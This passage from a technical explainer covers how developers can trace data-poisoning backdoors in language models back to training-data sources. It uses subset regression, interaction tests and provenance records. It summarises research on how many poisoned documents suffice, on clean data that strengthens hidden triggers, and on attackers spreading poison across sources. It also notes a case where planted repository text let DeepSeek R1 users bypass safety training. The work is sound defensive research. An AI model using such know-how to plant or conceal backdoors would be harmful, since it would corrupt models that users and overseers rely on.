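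Most of the extra models are trained at values of *p* where the sources have little effect. If any one source suffices, setting *p* = 1/*k* gives each source an effect of at least 0.37, however large *k* is. The number of models needed still grows, because each source is then in few of the subsets, but only in proportion to *k* log *N*. The usual grid of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 can miss values near 1/*k*. With 20 poisoned sources, any of which suffices, the average effect over that grid is 0.004, compared with 0.05 over all values of *p* from 0 to 1.

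The developer doesn't know *k* or *t*, but can find a suitable range of *p* from the pilot runs suggested earlier, which trace the average score against *p*. The slope of this curve at any *p* equals the sum of all the sources' effects at that *p* (Russo's formula). If any one of five sources suffices, the average score rises from 0 to 0.41 between *p* = 0 and *p* = 0.1, but only from 0.97 to 1 between *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 1. The developer should train most of the remaining models where the curve is steep.

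### How much poison is enough

The value of *t* in a real attack depends on how many poisoned documents the attack needs to succeed. Souly and colleagues provide the best evidence on this for language models. Their finding that 250 documents are enough and 100 are too few comes from 72 models trained from scratch. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much and twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data, and trained with three random seeds for each number of documents.

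The researchers tested each model by comparing how it continued 300 pieces of ordinary text with and without the trigger added at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size. Charts published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, show that the two largest models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The amount of clean data made little difference to when this happened.

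Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results suggest that if an attacker divided 250 poisoned documents equally among five of the company's sources, the attack would need three, four or all five of them, depending on where the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents. Two sources would contribute only 100, which was too few in the study. At *p* = 0.5, the effect of each source would be 0.38, 0.25 or 0.06, respectively. Lowering *p* to 0.1, which works well when any one source suffices, would make all five almost undetectable.

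A smaller stand-in model could also produce different estimates. If it takes 125 documents to poison the 13-billion-parameter model and 200 to poison the 600-million-parameter one, the attack requires three of the five sources in the large model and four in the small one. At *p* = 0.5, each source's estimated effect would then be a third smaller in the small model than in the large one.

A source's effect need not be proportional to the amount of poison it contains, so a developer shouldn't read its coefficient as a measure of that amount. Suppose three sources contain 140, 140 and 20 poisoned documents. If the threshold is 150, any two of them are enough, and at *p* = 0.5 each has an effect of 0.5, including the one with only 20 documents. If the threshold is 170, the two large sources are both necessary, and together they are enough. Their effects are still 0.5, but the third source has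 no effect, like source 96 in the earlier example.

The threshold is less sharp in a real model than in these examples, because the gibberish becomes stronger over a range of document counts. The threshold may also differ for other attacks. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

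Clean data had little effect on the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but in other settings an attack can depend on clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on poisoned data that had almost no effect until they mixed it with clean data of the same kind.

To make the poison, the researchers told a copy of the model to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Each request contained the name Michael, and they kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so no German appeared in the data. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written in response to requests without that name. The model fine-tuned on this mix answered in German 72.0% of the time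 when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name.

Longer training does not explain the difference. Clarke and colleagues trained another model on the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as they had used for the full mixture, and it still never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4.0%.

The effect also appeared in data where the answers themselves were unusual. In one experiment, the poison was 600 examples that paired the name Michael with archaic names of American birds. Earlier work found that training on such names could make a model write as if it were living in the 19th century. Trained on the poison alone, Qwen3-8B did this in 8.1% of its answers to questions containing the trigger name. When Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 examples with other user names and current bird names,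 the rate rose to 71.9%. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers found it lenient, so the exact rates are less certain than the increase.

They found a similar effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, whereas adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%.

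Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the model could associate German with either. The task is more prominent, and associating German with it takes a smaller change to the model. The behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean examples show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature.

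They express this with a small regression model. If there are *n*ₚ poisoned examples and *n*_c clean ones, the share of the planted behaviour that appears in response to the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c)).

Here *q* measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 0.76.

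The formula correctly predicts that unrelated data does not help. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell to 0%. However, the formula also wrongly predicts that poison alone can never work. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data. Clean data was therefore essential only over a certain range of poison counts.

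Too much clean data can also weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned examples, the share of German answers was 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean examples, and 0% and 2% in two runs with 200,000. A clean source could therefore raise the score in small subsets and lower it in large ones, so its average effect might be close to zero even though it matters in both.

All the language-model experiments used fine-tuning on two small models, so it is unknown how often clean data plays this role in pretraining.

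### Accusing an innocent source

Suppose vendor P supplied the 5,000 poisoned lists and vendor C supplied the 100,000 clean ones. The model answers in German 72% of the time if the subset contains both sources and never otherwise. Each source's average effect is therefore 0.72 times the chance that the other is present, or 0.36 at *p* = 0.5. The regression gives the clean source the same coefficient as the poisoned one.

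No regression on these scores can identify which of the two vendors planted the poison, because swapping the labels P and C in the membership table would leave every score unchanged. Changing *p* doesn't help, because it changes both effects equally. Knockoffs don't help either, because they limit false positives only among sources that have no influence on the score, and source C does influence it.

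The coefficient measures a source's causal contribution, meaning how much the behaviour changes when the source is present. A vendor's guilt depends instead on whether it put something in the data to cause that behaviour. The vendor of the earlier source with 20 poisoned documents may therefore be guilty even when the source's contribution is zero.

An innocent vendor is most at risk when it alone supplies nearly all the clean data that resembles the poison. If the 100,000 clean examples come from ten equal sources, Clarke and colleagues' formula, with the same constants, gives source P an effect of 0.75 at *p* = 0.5 and each clean source an effect of only 0.003, because almost any one of the ten is enough to bring out the backdoor. If they all come from a single source C, the effects are 0.40 for P and 0.36 for C. A developer should be especially careful when two suspect sources contain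 the same type of task and no other source does.

### A four-way test of two suspects

To find out how two suspects interact, the developer can keep all the other sources fixed and train models with both suspects, with each one alone, and with neither. The possible patterns include these:

| Relationship | Both | P only | C only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P causes the behaviour alone | high | high | low | low |
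| Either one suffices | high | high | high | low |
| They need each other | high | low | low | low |
| C strengthens P | high | moderate | low | low |
| Some other source also suffices | high | high | high | high |

Testing each suspect alone would be misleading in the third case, because both would look harmless. A developer who restored them one at a time might clear both vendors. Training only on one vendor's data has the same weakness, and the 5,000 poisoned lists would have passed such a test.

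The size of the interaction is

*U*(both) − *U*(P only) − *U*(C only) + *U*(neither).

If the seed noise is 0.10, as assumed earlier, three models per combination give the interaction estimate a standard error of about 0.12, so the test can reliably detect only large interactions. It takes 12 training runs, which would cost about $500,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Checking the existing subset models first would be cheaper. With 100 models at *p* = 0.5, about 25 have each combination, although they also differ in which other suspects they include.

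The test cannot distinguish an innocent vendor C from an accomplice, because two colluding vendors who each supplied half of an attack would also produce the pattern high, low, low, low. Reading the data may show which is the case, but poison like these number lists looks the same as clean data.

The developer could also replace source C with new data of the same type from a trusted supplier. If the backdoor still appears, source C contributed nothing that ordinary data could not. If the backdoor disappears, either source C contains something specific to the attack or the replacement wasn't similar enough. Replacing source P should remove the backdoor.

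Some of Clarke and colleagues' results bear on this test, although they did not propose it. They replaced the clean lists with random integers in the same format. Gemma-3-4b-it still learned the backdoor, but at a rate of 38–46%, compared with 88–98% when the original model wrote the clean lists. For Qwen3-8B, adding the random lists did not consistently strengthen the backdoor beyond what poison alone produced. In another experiment, the poison came from a model trained to be misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned Michael. The peak rate of misaligned answers was 74.6% when that model also wrote the clean examples and 33.6% when the original model wrote them. A weaker backdoor after replacement would therefore be weak evidence against vendor C, while a backdoor that survives would be fairly strong evidence in its favour.

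### Adding interaction terms

The regression can also estimate interactions directly if the developer adds a column for each pair of sources, equal to the product of their two entries. At *p* = 0.5, where the entries are +1 and −1, a behaviour that needs both P and C has the score

¼ + ¼*x*_P + ¼*x*_C + ¼*x*_P*x*_C,

and a behaviour that either source can cause has the score

¾ + ¼*x*_P + ¼*x*_C − ¼*x*_P*x*_C.

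The coefficients of the individual sources are the same in both cases, and the sign of the product's coefficient shows which it is.

With 400 sources, there are 79,800 pairs. Lin and colleagues' formula with *c* = 12 gives 207 models for two poisoned sources without interactions. Counting their product as a third non-zero coefficient, and all the pairs as candidates, raises this to roughly 590, though Lin and colleagues tested the formula only on individual sources. Including every group of three would add 10.6 million more columns. Running the ordinary regression first and then adding products only among the suspects requires far fewer columns, since ten suspects have just 45 pairs. However, this can miss a source whose individual effect was too weak to make it a suspect.

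Pairs are not always enough. If an attack needs any two of three sources, its score at *p* = 0.5 is

½ + ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − ¼*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

There is a three-way product but no two-way ones, so adding all 79,800 pairs would not improve the fit.

### Searching for interactions of any size

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for larger interactions without listing them all. The method was built to explain which words or sentences in a prompt jointly determine a language model's output, but the mathematics also applies to data sources. Like the formulas above, it writes the score as a sum of products of +1 and −1 entries, and it assumes that only a few products matter.

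The method chooses the subsets in a pattern that sorts all possible products into 256 groups and gives the sum of the coefficients in each group. Because few products matter, many groups contain only one that does. To identify that product, the method repeats the measurements with certain features switched between present and absent. Each repeat reverses the sign of the group's sum if the product contains an odd number of the switched features. The resulting sequence of signs identifies the product, and an error-correcting code makes this possible even if some signs are wrong. The procedure uses three different groupings.

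With Kang and colleagues' settings, the number of measurements is about 3 · 256 · 5 · log₂ *N*, or 33,000 for 400 sources. That is feasible when each measurement means running a finished model on one altered prompt, but for data sources it means training a model. At the prices assumed earlier, 33,000 training runs would cost about $53,000 for the small fine-tuning dataset and $32 million for pretraining models with 600 million parameters.

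In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of measurements about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of features interacts strongly, most of the groups formed by leaving out one member do too. Their method exploits this pattern with gradient-boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. It fits the trees to the scores of random subsets, then extracts the important products from the fitted trees. It predicted language-model outputs about 15–25% more accurately than LASSO.

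Butler and colleagues also applied the method to CIFAR-10 training images. It found near-duplicate images that substituted for one another, and images of different classes that influenced a prediction only in combination. These are the two relationships that matter for a divided attack. But they showed selected examples and did not plant any interactions, so we cannot tell from the results how often the method would find a poisoned pair.

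They warn that the trees may do worse when interactions lack the nested pattern. The two-of-three attack lacks it because it has a three-way product but no pairwise products. The trees would probably still work there, since each of the three sources has its own effect that the first split could pick up.

For 400 sources, even the smallest number of measurements that Butler and colleagues tested would be about 6,900. Both methods also use subsets that contain about half of the features on average. If any one of 20 sources could plant the backdoor, only about one such subset in a million would lack all 20, so neither method would find them. Lowering *p* is still the better remedy for that attack.

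A developer with a few hundred models can try a much simpler non-linear analysis by counting how many suspects each model's subset contains and plotting the average score against that count. With five suspects and 100 models at *p* = 0.5, the counts from zero to five would have about 3, 16, 31, 31, 16 and 3 models. If the score jumps between two suspects and three, the attack probably needs three. Unequal amounts of poison or an innocent source among the suspects would blur the jump. The developer should make the plot with models that were not used to choose the suspects. Otherwise, chance patterns in the scores could create a jump.

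## When the list of sources is wrong or the attack is widespread

The developer can only remove whole sources, as the list defines them. If the poisoned data is not in any listed source, or is split across several of them, every coefficient may be close to zero even though the backdoor is strong.

Comparing the average score at several inclusion probabilities helps to distinguish these failures. The table uses the earlier assumption that a model writes gibberish 85% of the time if it has the backdoor and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The last column gives the effect of one poisoned source (or document, in the fifth row) at *p* = 0.5.

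| Where the poison is | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 | Effect of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 217 only | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Data that every model trains on | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | none listed |
| Five sources, any one of which suffices | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 40 sources, any one of which suffices | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
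| 250 documents listed separately, if the attack needs 125 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Outside the recorded data and starting model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | none listed |

### Poison that is never removed

Suppose the company downloads a model that already has the backdoor and fine-tunes it on its 400 sources. Every subset model will also have the backdoor unless the fine-tuning erases it. The intercept is high, the coefficients are near zero, and the scores vary only because of the random seeds. Anything shared by every subset model has the same entry in every row of the table, so the regression cannot separate its effect from the intercept.

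Other fixed ingredients leave the same pattern. The developer may add the same example conversations to every run so that the models can answer questions, or a colleague may have added files without logging them. The prompt may also be so strange that any model answers it with gibberish. To check, the developer can score the starting model, then train a new model from scratch on trusted data alone. If the new model behaves normally, the developer can add the fixed ingredients back one at a time, or list them as extra sources in a new round of subsets.

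A fixed ingredient can also make a listed source look more powerful than it is. If the attack needs 125 poisoned documents, and the example conversations contain 90 and source 217 contains 60, the regression assigns source 217 the full effect of 0.80, even though that source could not plant the backdoor by itself. Training on source 217 without the conversations would show this.

In the opposite case, the released model writes gibberish but none of the subset models do. The developer should retrain on all the recorded data, using the original recipe and several seeds. If the gibberish returns, the subsets were probably too small to contain enough poison. If it doesn't, the cause probably lies outside the records. In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe one possibility, a *model swap*, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it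 for the real one. They recommend signing saved versions of the model and comparing checksums, short codes that are computed from a file and change if anyone alters it.

### The same content in several sources

Web crawls overlap, and websites copy one another. If five sources each hold a full copy of the poison, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The average score still falls when *p* is low, which does not happen when the poison is never removed.

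The handwriting test by Lin and colleagues in effect tested this problem, though they did not present it that way, because all ten poisoned writers had the same copied images. If one copy was enough for the attack, only models trained without any poison would have avoided it. At *p* = 0.5, that would be about two of 1,900 models. The grid from 0.2 to 0.8 would have produced about 50 at *p* = 0.2 alone, which may explain why it found so many more of the poisoned writers.

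The developer can check for duplication directly by searching the data for identical and nearly identical documents. All copies of a document can then be moved into a separate source and included or removed together. A high coefficient for this new source would show that the duplicated material matters, but not who published it first.

Deleting the duplicates before training the subset models is riskier. Suppose an attacker wrote 50 documents and each appears in five sources. If repeated copies count as much as distinct documents, the original model was trained on the equivalent of 250 poisoned documents, enough for the attack that Souly and colleagues studied. After deduplication only 50 remain, and the backdoor may disappear from every subset model. The regression would also attribute any remaining effect entirely to the source whose copy the software happened to keep.

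### One actor behind many sources

A single attacker can control sources that look unrelated. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data of the language model DeepSeek R1 and allowed users to bypass its safety training. A developer who treated each repository as a separate source would have had several poisoned sources from one person.

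Filtering can leave the surviving poison spread across more websites. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. An attacker who posts on that scale will probably use many websites, and the poisoned documents that get past the filter may be scattered among them.

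Sparse regression loses its advantage when many sources are poisoned. The error bound is proportional to √(*k* log *N* / *M*), which equals 0.24 with one poisoned source among 400 and 100 models. Keeping it at 0.24 takes 500 models for five poisoned sources, 4,000 for 40 and 20,000 for 200. At the prices assumed earlier, 4,000 subset versions of the 13-billion-parameter model would cost about $84 million. The developer would need even more models if the sources can substitute for one another, because each source's effect also shrinks. With 4,000 models for 400 sources, the developer no longer needs to assume sparsity, since ordinary least squares can estimate every coefficient.

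LASSO may select no sources, or it may return a long list that keeps changing as the developer adds models. The average score is often high at every value of *p* in the usual grid, as in the row for 40 sources, so the developer has to lower *p* well below 0.2 to see the score fall.

Baracaldo and colleagues found the same limit when removing one device at a time. With 100 data points per device, their defence stopped improving accuracy once half the devices were compromised, because both models they compared had trained on mostly poisoned data. For future work, they suggest starting from trusted data and adding one untrusted source at a time.

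This should work well for a backdoor that any one of many sources can plant, because the other poisoned sources are absent from each run. It takes 400 training runs, but if 20 trusted sources of average size are enough to train a usable model, each run uses about 5% of the data. All 400 then use as much compute as 21 full runs, compared with 50 for the usual 100 subset models. The variant misses any source that contains too little poison to plant the backdoor alone.

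### Choosing the grouping afterwards

An attacker who knows about the method benefits from spreading the poison, but this requires access to more sources, any one of which may expose the others. The attacker must also choose the accounts or websites before training, whereas the developer can regroup the data afterwards by anything in the records, such as registration date, payment details or page type.

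Regrouping the sources can help even without training new models. Suppose an attacker controls 40 of the 400 sources, and each adds 0.02 to the gibberish rate. With 100 models at *p* = 0.5, each source has a coefficient of 0.01, about the same as its standard error, so none stands out. If the records show that the same company registered all 40, the developer can add up their entries in each row and divide by √40, which keeps the variance of the new column at 1. The combined coefficient is √40 times as large, or 0.063, while the standard error remains about 0.01. Finding the individual sources with the same confidence would take about 4,000 models.

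The developer must choose the group using the records, not the coefficients. Combining the 40 sources with the largest coefficients would give a result about 11 standard errors from zero even if no source had any effect. Trying many groupings also requires a stricter threshold. With 500 candidate groups, a coefficient has to be almost four standard errors from zero to keep the overall risk of a false accusation at 5%, a threshold the group in the example would pass.

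Combining columns doesn't help if any one of the 40 sources can plant the backdoor, because at *p* = 0.5 all 40 are absent from only about one subset in a trillion. The developer then has to draw new subsets in which the 40 sources are included or excluded together. That reduces *k* from 40 to 1, and the group becomes as easy to find as source 217.

It may be better to group the data by type of content than by website. The attackers Graf and colleagues describe posted in comment sections across the web, so grouping by website would give thousands of poisoned sources. Separating comments from articles could put nearly all of the poison in one source.

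Grouping accounts at random spreads an attacker's accounts across many sources. If an attacker had controlled 20 accounts in Lin and colleagues' main Amazon test, the accounts would probably have ended up in about 20 of the 1,000 sources. Grouping by the date of the first review, as in the two-level test, would keep the accounts together if the attacker had started using them at about the same time. An attacker who anticipates this can vary the dates, so the developer should keep several kinds of records that are hard to fake.

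### Sources that are too large or too small

If a source is too large, the regression may identify it correctly, but discarding it may still be a bad decision. Discarding source 217 for its 250 poisoned documents, for example, could also remove hundreds of thousands of clean ones. A warning sign is that when the developer retrains without the source, the model produces less gibberish but its ordinary performance also drops.

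Baracaldo and colleagues found that this drawback can outweigh the benefit of grouping. They compared their defence with calibrated RONI, an older defence that judges data points individually. With a tenth of the devices compromised, grouping gave accuracy seven percentage points higher than RONI when each device supplied ten data points, but six points lower when each supplied 50. They suggest defining groups by several features at once, such as device and firmware version.

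If the developer did not plan a two-level design, they can split source 217 afterwards and keep everything else fixed. For example, they can divide it by month, retrain with only half the months, and repeat with whichever half still causes gibberish. With 20 months and three seeds per step, this takes about 15 training runs. If neither half causes gibberish alone, the poison is probably spread over both, and dividing by contributor may work better.

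Sources that are too small cause the reverse problem. If every document is its own source and the attack needs 125 of the 250 poisoned ones, each has an effect of only 0.04 at *p* = 0.5. The standard error with 100 models is about 0.08, so no coefficient stands out. The average score still rises sharply with *p*, and at *p* = 0.5 the scores vary far more than seed noise can explain. This pattern suggests that the data matters but the sources are too small. Merging documents by website or contributor and drawing new subsets would test this.

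### Several attacks at once

A training set can contain several unrelated backdoors without obviously damaging the model. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues planted up to seven in one image classifier for *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025). The triggers included a small patch, a single pixel and a faint pattern over the whole picture. The models learned all the attacks, and their accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

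On CIFAR-10, the attacks still succeeded 63% of the time on average against the eight existing defences that Alex and colleagues tested. One of these, Neural Cleanse, looks for a class that is unusually easy to trigger compared with the median class. When attackers target many classes, the median shifts too and no class looks unusual. Another defence removes a set number of examples, starting with those the model learns fastest, so one quickly learned attack can account for all of them and leave the other attacks untouched.

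In random-subset regression, a second backdoor need not interfere with the search for the first, but the results will not show it unless the developer measures it. Scoring each suspected behaviour separately keeps *k* small. A broad outcome score, such as the rate of any harmful behaviour, would combine the causes of several attacks, which increases *k* and hides which source causes which behaviour.

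Attacks can also strengthen one another. On a set of traffic-sign pictures, the single-pixel attack succeeded about 1% of the time alone but over 90% of the time alongside five others. If another attack strengthened the gibberish attack in this way, the regression could give a high coefficient to that other attack's source. A developer who found no gibberish in that source might wrongly conclude that its vendor was innocent. The four-way test would reveal the dependence, and the developer might find the other attack's trigger by reading its source.

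Alex and colleagues developed BaDLoss to find attacks with no known symptom. The method records the model's error on every training example throughout a short training run and compares each record with those of 250 examples known to be clean. It then removes the 40% of examples that differ most and retrains. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of the simultaneous attacks to 8%.

BaDLoss's false alarms make it hard to use for accusing anyone. On the traffic signs, it removed 95% of the poisoned examples, but also 26% of the clean ones in the most common classes and 53% in the rarest. A vendor with unusual but honest data could therefore look worse than a poisoner. The method also relies on training on the same examples repeatedly, which is unusual in language-model pretraining. A developer could still use it to choose which behaviours to test for, then measure those behaviours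 on the subset models.

### Records that make regrouping possible

Most of these checks depend on information that developers must save before training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable web address and timestamp for each piece of pretraining data, and the name of the model that generated each piece of synthetic data. The timestamps can help show which copy of a document came first. The model names would let a developer group data from several vendors who all used the same compromised model.

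They also recommend logging every filter and change a company applies to its data. If someone adds poison while cleaning or translating documents, it may end up in hundreds of sources whose suppliers did nothing wrong. The log would let the developer group documents by processing step. They propose closer scrutiny of data from outside suppliers and research into records that show who has handled it. To protect the data, they recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for any change, and regular checks that the files are unaltered.

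Banerjee and Aarne list finding the training examples behind a known backdoor as an important open problem. They consider it more tractable than filtering out all poison, since there may be few catastrophically bad behaviours. They want the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary security standards that include tracking where data came from. The standards would have three levels, meant to defend against attackers with budgets from $1 million to $1 billion. They acknowledge that many of these measures would slow developers down, and call for research into making them easier to adopt.
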